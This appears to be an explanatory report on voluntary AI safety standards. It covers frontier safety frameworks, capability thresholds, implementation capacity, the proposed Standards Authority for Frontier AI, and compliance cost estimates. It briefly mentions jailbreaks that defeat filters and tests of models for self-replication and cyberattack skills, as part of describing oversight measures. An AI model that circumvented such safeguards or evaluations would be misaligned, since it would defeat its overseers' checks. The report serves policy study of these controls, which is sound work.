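# Voluntary AI safety standards: who adopts them and who has the capacity to implement them

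## What are voluntary AI safety standards, and what does it take to implement one?

A voluntary AI safety standard is a published set of practices for developing or using artificial intelligence that no law requires an organisation to follow. Governments, standards bodies, companies and non-profits write them. Gupta (2024) reported in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* that the AI Standards Hub, a British project that catalogues such documents, listed almost 300, and that it was difficult to tell how far the industry had adopted them.

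Voluntary AI safety standards include several kinds of document. Technical standards come from formal standards bodies and contain requirements that an outsider can check. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. ISO/IEC (2023) describes it as the first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The standard governs how the organisation runs itself and sets no limits on what a model may do.

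A risk framework divides the work of finding and reducing risks into parts, and each user decides how much of it to apply. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

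A commitment is a public promise by a named company. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

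A code of practice describes specific ways for firms to meet a general duty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the EU's code as a voluntary tool with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code helps companies meet legal duties that apply whether or not they sign it.

These kinds overlap. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which is a company's own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that signatories of the EU code must write much the same document, and that a California law has required one from large frontier developers since January 2026.

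Three groups are supposed to use the standards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the audience for the Seoul commitments and for the EU code's safety chapter, which the European Commission considers relevant to only a small number of providers. Other developers and deployers are far more numerous. A deployer is an organisation that uses or builds on someone else's AI system, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature". Regulators need to understand the standards well enough to judge what companies tell them, including the details that the Seoul signatories could not publish but undertook to share with trusted parties such as their home governments.

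### Adoption, implementation and effect

Adoption is an organisation's declaration that it will follow a standard. A signature, an endorsement or a certificate is enough to prove it. Signing takes little effort. A provider joins the EU code by emailing a completed form to the Commission. Adoption can also be partial. The AI company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the legal duties on transparency and copyright. A certificate is better evidence than a signature because it requires an audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the organisation's management system, and the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

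Implementing a standard means putting its requirements into practice. The evidence that a company has done so is in its job descriptions, test results, incident logs and the minutes of meetings where someone decided whether to release a model. Most of this evidence stays inside the company. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists what outsiders would want to know about testing: which internal groups and outside bodies are responsible for it, what resources and support they have, and how much time they get.

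A standard's effect on risk is the hardest thing to show. It requires evidence that there was less harm, or that users had access to less dangerous capabilities, than there would have been without the standard. No such comparison exists for catastrophes that have never happened. In 2023 NIST left the evaluation of its own framework's effectiveness to future work. In place of measurements, there is mostly expert opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the area of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These results are useful for deciding what to try, but they cannot show that audited models did less harm than unaudited ones, and technical feasibility does not mean there are enough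 auditors.

An organisation that adopts a standard but shows no sign of following it may have been unable to do the work, chosen not to do it, or done it without disclosing it. Outsiders easily confuse these cases. Zhang and colleagues mention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not disclose the evaluations. Anyone scoring DeepSeek on its publications alone would have recorded a failure to test. The distinction matters because funding helps an organisation that lacks the means to do the work, but not one that is unwilling.

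### The parts of implementation capacity

Implementation capacity is what an organisation needs to do the work a standard requires. It has six parts, and the standards mention most of them, usually in a line or two.

- Staff, meaning people with hours set aside for the task. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", with no figure for what is sufficient.
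- Skills. ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on competence, and the NIST framework includes risk-management training for an organisation's personnel and partners. A good compliance lawyer can draft an AI policy and still have no idea how to test a model for hacking ability.
- Money, for salaries, computing time and outside auditors. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones, depending on their capabilities and resources.
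- Tools: test sets, the software to run them, and written procedures for interpreting the results. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, place assessment procedures and assessment tools in separate layers below standards, and argue that neither the NIST framework nor the EU's AI Act supplies the detailed procedure that consistent implementation needs. An organisation told to assess fairness, but given no method or benchmark, has to find or invent one.
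- Access to information. A deployer depends on the developer for knowledge of how a model behaves, and as NIST notes, the developer may not be open about the risk measures it used. The developer, for its part, often does not know what customers will do with the system.
- Authority to stop or delay a release. The NIST framework makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on "roles, responsibilities and authorities".

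Money can buy some of the other five. Anyone who can pay for computing time can get it within days, but hiring experienced staff takes months. Money cannot give a safety team the right to overrule the head of product.

### One commitment, step by step

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, commits each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to assess whether a model has crossed them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model. This commitment is only a few sentences long, but carrying it out for a single risk, help with cyberattacks, takes at least five steps.

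The company begins with a threat model, which describes who could use the AI system to do what damage, and how. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes one of Google's, in which a model helps so much with high-impact cyberattacks that attackers' costs fall by a factor of ten or more. To write such a threat model responsibly, someone has to know what these attacks cost now and which stage holds attackers back. Few people know this, and some of them work for intelligence agencies and cannot talk about it. A company without this knowledge will still produce a threshold, but it will be vague or arbitrary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, found that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind's framework referred to "ongoing analysis"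 without giving the details. Both companies may well have had better reasons than they published, but the Seoul text requires the explanation as well as the threshold.

Developers must then test the model against the threshold, and they are likely to lack a suitable tool. A threshold can state a risk directly, for instance by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage, but nobody can measure that number in a laboratory. Developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and look for tasks that test for those capabilities. The tasks may fit the threat model badly. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe, sets one of its red lines at "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" and prescribes benchmarks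 such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench for checking it. Those benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions, and a high score on them does not establish that a novice could make a pathogen.

The amount of computing power used in training is easier to measure. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) saw an advantage in using this figure because outsiders can verify it, but they widely agreed that it should not be the only criterion, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

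Then people have to run the test, on computers that other teams also want. They must give the model suitable software and enough attempts to show its best performance, and specialists have to review what it did. A company short of staff, computing power or time will run fewer attempts with cruder software, and the model will score lower. A dangerous model tested badly can therefore get the same low score as a harmless model tested well. To interpret a score, readers need to know how many people ran the test and how many weeks they had.

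If the model does cross the line, the company needs safeguards that already work: filters that block attempts to plan an attack, defences against "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat those filters), and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Building these can take months, so a company that starts on the day of the bad result is too late. An alarm set below the real threshold gives it time to prepare. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. The EU code has a similar device. Zhang and colleagues explain that signatories should define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their own models will get beyond the highest tier. At this step, a company usually lacks early engineering work on a danger that had not yet appeared when it set its budget. Signatories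 of the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", so a safeguard that was adequate last year may not be adequate now.

Finally, someone has to act on the result, and that person needs the authority to hold back a product with a launch date. If the safety lead can only advise, the launch can go ahead against their recommendation, even if they have the right threat model, a good test and plenty of computing power. Companies also have little outside guidance on how to respond, as participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* did not agree on what measures companies should take after a breach.

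Each step depends on the one before, so moderate weaknesses add up. If each of the five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 59% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The Seoul text contains the same commitments for Google as for Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer.

### Absorptive capacity and decoupling

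Two ideas from the study of organisations help to explain why a standard may fail to take hold. The first is absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew on psychology, including an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cited research showing that firms which do their own research and development make better use of other people's. On this view, a free, public standard is most useful to organisations that already have relevant expertise, even though they need it least.

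Their argument also bears on the common practice of adopting AI standards by appointing one responsible person. Cohen and Levinthal call someone who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues a gatekeeper. They warn that a few gatekeepers may not be enough, since colleagues need some background to use what they hear. When technology changes fast and nobody can predict where in the firm a piece of knowledge will matter, they favor exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside developments. They add that a firm which does not invest in a field early may be shut out of it later. Their subject was commercial innovation, so applying the argument to safety work is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the mechanism they describe is about learning, whatever its purpose.

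Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper. Conforming brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, and organisations protect these gains by keeping the formal structures separate from their daily work. As more organisations conform, the expectation to conform grows stronger, as the review chapter *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* explains. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a standard is useful.

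In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but does not follow it, as when a company publishes a threshold and never tests its models against it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule has little connection with its intended result, as when a company runs every biology quiz in its framework even though the quizzes are weak evidence about real attacks. More staff and money might close a gap between policy and practice, but in the second case they would only produce more quizzes.

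Neither form requires bad faith, and it is often hard to tell inability from unwillingness from outside, though the timing of a fix occasionally helps. Gupta recounts that in March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that several image generators, including Midjourney, would produce fake election pictures despite official policies against election misinformation. A few days after the group published its findings, the Associated Press found that Midjourney had added measures against fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Because Midjourney acted within days of the bad publicity, it probably had the means to do so beforehand. But blocking fake images of two famous men is much easier than enforcing a whole policy on election misinformation, and the quick fix doesn't show whether Midjourney could have enforced the whole policy.

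## Who writes the standards, and who pays for the writing?

Writing a safety standard, much like following one, takes people who know the subject and someone to pay them for the work. The people who write AI safety standards are mostly experts on the committees of formal standards bodies, civil servants at government institutes, employees of the leading AI companies and their joint associations, and researchers funded by philanthropic grants.

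### Formal standards bodies and government institutes

SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC whose members are countries, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Each country's national standards body gathers local experts, sends some to the drafting groups and casts one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. The experts' employers pay them, not ISO, so a company the size of Microsoft can make standards work part of somebody's job for years, while a charity with ten staff would have to give up as much as a tenth of its staff time to do the same.

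The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, also works through national delegations. It is writing the standards that will support the EU's AI Act, and it is behind schedule. The EU partly funds a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in European standards work. These organisations can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

It is hard to find out who employs the experts, because ISO's website lists the participating countries but not the companies behind the individuals. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, describes technical bodies of this kind as "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured)". A captured body is one that an industry has steered to serve its own interests. Schiff, who analysed more than 500 AI standards, thinks these bodies have gained power because legislators agree that AI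 should be safe and fair but leave others to work out what that requires. Such delegation is common. Research that Schiff cites found that more than 99% of major US laws between 1947 and 2016 gave meaningful responsibility to government agencies. Unlike standards committees, however, those agencies answer to elected officials.

Some countries are only starting to build the expertise they would need to help write standards. allAfrica reports that Eswatini's national standards body and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI safety and standards centre in October. The centre will train standards officers, auditors and regulators, and its founders want a laboratory that tests AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure. The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and a companion standard on risk management. It also aims to make Africa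 less reliant on outside institutions for evaluating AI. For now, though, it is learning to apply existing standards, and it cannot offer certification until it has accreditation, qualified staff and validated methods.

NIST pays its authors out of the US federal budget and lets anyone comment on its drafts. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments on drafts of its AI risk framework. Commenting is free, but a useful comment takes hours of an expert's time, and NIST's staff decide what to do with it. NIST also depends on politicians for its money and instructions. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law review article that argues for private standards, points to the sharp rise in hostility towards federal agencies under the second Trump administration. It also lists lower costs for government among the advantages of having private bodies write standards.

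### Company associations and philanthropic money

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to write a frontier safety framework. Its members pay for it, and only companies that build frontier models can join. The people who write the guidance therefore know the work first-hand, but the membership rule excludes the deployers who have to rely on the results and the small developers who might one day have to follow the same practices.

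The Forum's founders and several philanthropists also started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model. The money is for independent researchers, largely to develop better tests of frontier models.

Philanthropists also pay people to think about standards full-time. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose framework for classifying AI harms Mueller and Yoo cite. Grants like this fund specialists who have no other job and no product to sell. Committees and agencies often lack such people.

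Grant-funded authors aren't entirely separate from the companies, however. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and researchers move between the companies and the non-profits. Funders' interests also affect which standards get written. Funders who worry most about catastrophe will pay for work on thresholds for biological weapons, but a hospital that wants a simple procedure for checking a diagnostic tool will probably have to look elsewhere.

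Some standards emerge without a committee. Mueller and Yoo mention CUDA, the chip company Nvidia's programming platform, which became the industry standard because nearly everyone used it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that safety practices can spread in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible among laboratories that compete for the same few hundred researchers. It would have little effect on an insurance company or a regional hospital, because neither recruits those researchers.

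### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving industry-funded authors a much larger role in writing standards. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI along the lines of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is funded by industry and oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, according to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

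Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests were reliable, developers would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the American market. Models that scored below the threshold would be exempt. Hassabis expected the body to consult the laboratories on its first tests and later to write its own, which it would keep secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass them.

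Hassabis wrote that the body's funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Otherwise it could not afford world-class specialists or enough computing power for large-scale testing. He did not say whether companies would pay a compulsory levy or choose how much to give. This matters because a company can threaten to withhold a voluntary contribution. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to see the body at work before the end of the year.

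In this first version, the SEC would oversee the new body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune added that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

The companies took up the idea of a standards body without waiting for the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would help to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". In the same post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, he said that industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. In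 *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols and argued that the United States should lead the work.

Three days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan, and the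 White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got any further involved.

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That could be its most useful task, since the Seoul commitments leave so much for each company to decide.

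The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to do all the testing frontier models require. The group had not settled membership either, but it expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments and apply the standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Those developers could then be subject to standards they did not help write.

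The group was considering Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. Both are obvious choices on merit. But if Barnes took the post, the head of an evaluation organisation would be advising the body that decides which evaluators qualify. So few people have the right knowledge that almost any of them would bring a similar conflict.

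The authority does not appear to have opened by the end of November 2026. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the joint work, but the name, the list of tasks and the launch date come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers the authority would have. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding one. Meyer and Rowan described much the same behaviour in 1977.

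### The objection to a small group of authors

The sharpest public criticism has come from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, who in September 2026 accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports his argument that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

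Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest here too. His complaint is still reasonable, because Cohere signed the same Seoul commitments as Google but was not among the three companies that created the body that may decide what those commitments require.

Lawyers have also warned that coordination between the big laboratories could count as a restriction of output, which would break American antitrust law. Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while Lehane thinks none is necessary. They may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies agree on limits to the speed of AI progress as well as on common safety standards, and says some forms of coordination will need government support. An agreement to slow down is much closer to a cartel's restriction of output than an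 agreement on how to report accidents is.

A small group of authors can also disadvantage competitors unintentionally. People who write a procedure tend to assume that everyone following it has the same staff, tools and vocabulary as they do. Hassabis's proposal lists practices for frontier laboratories, including technical documentation for each model, strong internal cybersecurity, checks on key personnel and enough resources for safety research. Google already has departments for most of these. A company of 60 people that trained one very good model would have to create them, possibly all in the same year.

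The 30-day review would also be harder on such a company. Google can sell its existing products while it waits, but a start-up with one model and six months of cash would lose a sixth of the time it has left. The tests could also favour established companies like Google. If the laboratories help to design the first tests, those tests will probably run most easily on the laboratories' own software and require evidence in the form that their safety teams already produce. Outsiders would then probably lack the absorptive capacity to make good use of a standard, even if its text were clear and free.

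This argument has limits. Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier, so most small companies would never face his tests. Some requirements are also demanding because the work itself is hard. Finding out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen takes biologists, a secure place to work and a lot of time, no matter who writes the standard.

More authors would not necessarily make standards easier to use, either. The 500-odd standards in Schiff's analysis come from many bodies, and Schiff finds that organisations facing so many overlapping documents become confused, put off choosing or comply only superficially. A company without specialists would struggle to tell which standards are good.

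### The case for letting the experts write

Mueller and Yoo offer the fullest defence of private standards. They argue only that private bodies do better than the realistic alternative, which for them is mainly traditional government regulation. They believe that private firms collectively know more about AI than regulators do. They also argue that government rules tend to freeze technology, because a company that finds a better method must keep using the official one until the regulator updates the rules. One of their examples is the Clipper Chip, an American government encryption standard that few people adopted. The government abandoned it within a few years, after a researcher found serious flaws in it.

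Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that large firms can hire AI specialists or consultants and that small and medium-sized firms often cannot, but they see this as a reason to want detailed standards. If a law requires safe AI and threatens penalties without explaining what to do, a small firm has to work out good practice by itself, and a concrete standard spares it that work. This is true for keeping a log of incidents, which an ordinary office can do once someone has written down what belongs in the log. A standard helps much less with measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks, because following the instructions takes most of the expertise needed to write them.

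A small group can also work faster. ISO standards usually take about three years, and Hassabis wants his body to revise its tests roughly every quarter. Mueller and Yoo give a supporting example from the 1990s. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and several browser developers grew tired of the "endless philosophical rat holes" at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body, and left to found their own, the World Wide Web Consortium. The new body did much to enable the web's rapid growth. However, the browser companies all gained from web pages that worked everywhere. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards will only cost a company money, at least in the short term, and working faster does not help much with those.

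An open process does not guarantee broad participation. The Internet Engineering Task Force has no formal membership requirement, and anyone can join its mailing lists or attend its three meetings a year. Few standards bodies are easier to enter, but participants still need time to read, argue and travel. A smaller committee that paid the expenses of a hospital, a consumer group and two start-ups might represent more interests than an open one whose active members all work for large companies.

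Mueller and Yoo's argument does not fully apply to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They defend standards that come from open processes with many kinds of participants, but three companies are designing the authority. They also rely on competition between standards bodies, because people who dislike one body can take their work to another, as Berners-Lee did. That option would disappear if passing one body's tests became a condition of entering the American market, as Hassabis proposed.

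Another of their safeguards is the threat of regulation, which gives companies a reason to write rules strict enough to keep the government away. That threat was not very strong in September 2026, because the draft executive order had stalled and Congress was moving slowly before the midterm elections. Mueller and Yoo can still point to existing law. A company whose careless use of AI causes injury may have to pay damages, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive product claims, which could include a false claim to follow a standard.

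The companies themselves do not say that private standards are enough. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a passage that the blogger thezvi singles out as conclusive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders went further at an event in Washington, calling for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

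### Telling capture from expertise

Evidence of whether a standards committee was chosen purely for knowledge or to protect AI companies has to come from what the committee does, because a list of its members can't settle the question. If only a few hundred people understand how to test a frontier model and most of them work for five companies, committees chosen for either reason would include many of the same people.

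Critics expect capture to work in two opposite directions. Gomez fears rules so demanding that competitors cannot keep up. The critics whom Mueller and Yoo answer fear a race to the bottom, in which companies take their work to whichever body lets them write the weakest rules. Both could be right about different clauses of the same document. A captured standard would tend to be strict where its authors are already strong and vague where compliance would burden them. Experts who had not been captured would write strict rules where the danger is greatest, even when those rules hurt their own employers.

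The strongest evidence against capture would therefore be a rule that costs its authors money. If the new authority made Google or Anthropic delay a profitable model, or run a test that neither had done before, the charge of capture would be much weaker. If every requirement matched what the three founders were already doing, that would be weaker evidence in the other direction, since experts also tend to write down what they do. Vague wording is ambiguous too, because a loose rule on risk reports may simply mean that nobody has found a tighter one. Thezvi, who wants independent audits of companies' risk reports, cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company would find difficult to game.

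It would help to have competent outsiders try out the demanding rules. The authority could pay a university laboratory or a smaller developer such as Cohere to follow a draft, and could record where the testers got stuck. If they failed for lack of biologists or computing power, the task itself would probably be the difficulty. If they failed because the procedure assumed software or data that only the founders have, the authors could rewrite it, and would look bad if they refused. The trial could also compare the official method with a cheaper one. If the cheaper method was equally good at finding dangerous models, authors who rejected it would have to explain why.

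Where the frontier threshold is set deserves the same attention, because it determines who has to submit to the tests. A benchmark score that included a competitor's open-source model but excluded an equally dangerous product from a founder would be hard to defend on grounds of expertise. To check any of this, outsiders need to see the drafts, the objections and the reasons the objections were rejected. NIST publishes the comments it receives, but ISO committees keep most of their working papers private.

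## What does implementation cost in staff, money and time?

A trial in which outsiders followed a draft standard would also show how many hours the work takes. Few organisations have published a record of those hours. Most of the available figures are forecasts, and most of these estimate the cost of complying with a law, because governments often have to estimate the cost to businesses before they adopt one. Organisations that write voluntary standards have no such obligation.

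### What the work consists of

AI safety standards differ in wording and strictness, but an organisation that takes one seriously ends up with much the same list of jobs.

| Work | What it involves | What makes it grow | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finding every AI system in use and naming someone responsible for it | Number of departments and systems | Whenever staff buy, change or retire a system |
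| Risk assessment | Working out who could suffer harm, how, and what would prevent it | Each system and each new use | After any important change |
| Testing | Measuring accuracy, reliability and resistance to misuse | Each system and each version | At every major update |
| Documentation | Writing templates once, then a file for each system | Each system | With every change to the system |
| Monitoring | Watching how the system behaves in use | Each system in use | All the time |
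| Incident handling | Setting up a procedure, then investigating what goes wrong | Number of incidents | With each incident |
| Audit | Showing an outsider that all this happens | Size of the organisation and scope of the audit | Usually every year |

Reading the standard, writing the policies and training the staff are fixed costs, whether the organisation runs one AI system or fifty. It has to repeat risk assessment and testing for each system, although the second usually takes less time than the first. A budget that covers only the first year will leave out most of the monitoring and all of the repeat audits.

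### The European figures of 17% and €400,000

The figures cited most in discussions of cost are an overhead of up to 17% on an AI system and about €400,000 for a small company. Both come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the AI Act.

The 17% is the yearly cost of meeting five requirements for one "AI unit", a notional system that costs €170,000 to develop. The requirements concern training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Renda and colleagues split each requirement into small tasks, such as checking data or holding meetings, and used standard German government tables to estimate how long each task takes. The tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues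 then added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data. The total was €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000.

This figure assumes a company that does none of the work already. Renda and colleagues lowered it to €18,629, or 11%, after allowing for existing good practice and learning over time. That discount is partly guesswork, since they assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, would save half. Other choices lowered the estimate, which excludes outside lawyers and consultants and mostly ignores the one-off cost of getting used to new rules. Companies also told the researchers that the rate of €32 an hour was too low. At €80 an hour, the same 343 hours would cost about €27,400.

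The €400,000 would instead pay for a quality management system, meaning the written procedures and checks by which a company controls its products, and for outside audits to check that it works. The numbers come from interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of the electronics company Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that had no such system and was bringing one medical device to market. Setting up the quality system would cost it €80,100 to €160,100. An information security system, audits of both systems, training and paperwork for the product would bring the one-off total to between €193,000 and €330,050. The first year's upkeep would add €71,400, most of it for one full-time employee, so the company would spend between €264,400 and €401,450 in all. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic.

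A company that already had a quality system would pay one-off costs of €117,750 to €174,800. Having an approved outside body examine a single product would cost much less, at €16,800 to €23,000, but experts said such bodies seldom examine medical software this way because they lack the expertise and fear liability for defects they miss.

Later writers dropped most of these conditions. Benjamin Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Some of the original researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which they had assumed to be 10% of the total, and only to companies that meet none of the requirements already. Applying 17% to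 all forecast European spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 gives about €31 billion. After accounting for what companies already do, the researchers' own upper estimates for high-risk systems in the same years add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

Their objection to the €400,000 figure was weaker. They suggested that the think tank had probably added set-up and upkeep costs together, but their own study had already given that total. An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor objected more convincingly that the estimate was the maximum for a company of 100 people, while the think tank had applied it to companies of up to 50. For a company of 50, Renda and colleagues calculated €216,000 to €319,000.

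The two sides also disagreed about whether most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought most did, so it would be "misleading" to count the cost of one. That is more plausible for established manufacturers than for start-ups. Renda and colleagues themselves thought smaller companies were less likely to have one.

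Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, made the figure still less accurate when he wrote that a quality system costs "at least €400,000", which was actually the maximum. He wrote that this would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%. On his assumption of €1 million in profit, the lower estimate would reduce profits by 26% in the first year, and upkeep would reduce them by about 7% a year after that.

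Researchers repeat the numbers too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites both as a reason companies may look for loopholes, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites both in arguing for automation. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson) relies on the same study and the Commission's own assessment. The many citations therefore go back to very few original estimates.

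### How far the figures apply to voluntary standards

Keeping records, planning human oversight and testing for errors take about as long under a voluntary standard as under a law, so the hours for individual tasks carry over reasonably well. For one modest AI system in a company that starts from nothing, a usable first guess is 343 hours plus a fifth of an employee's time.

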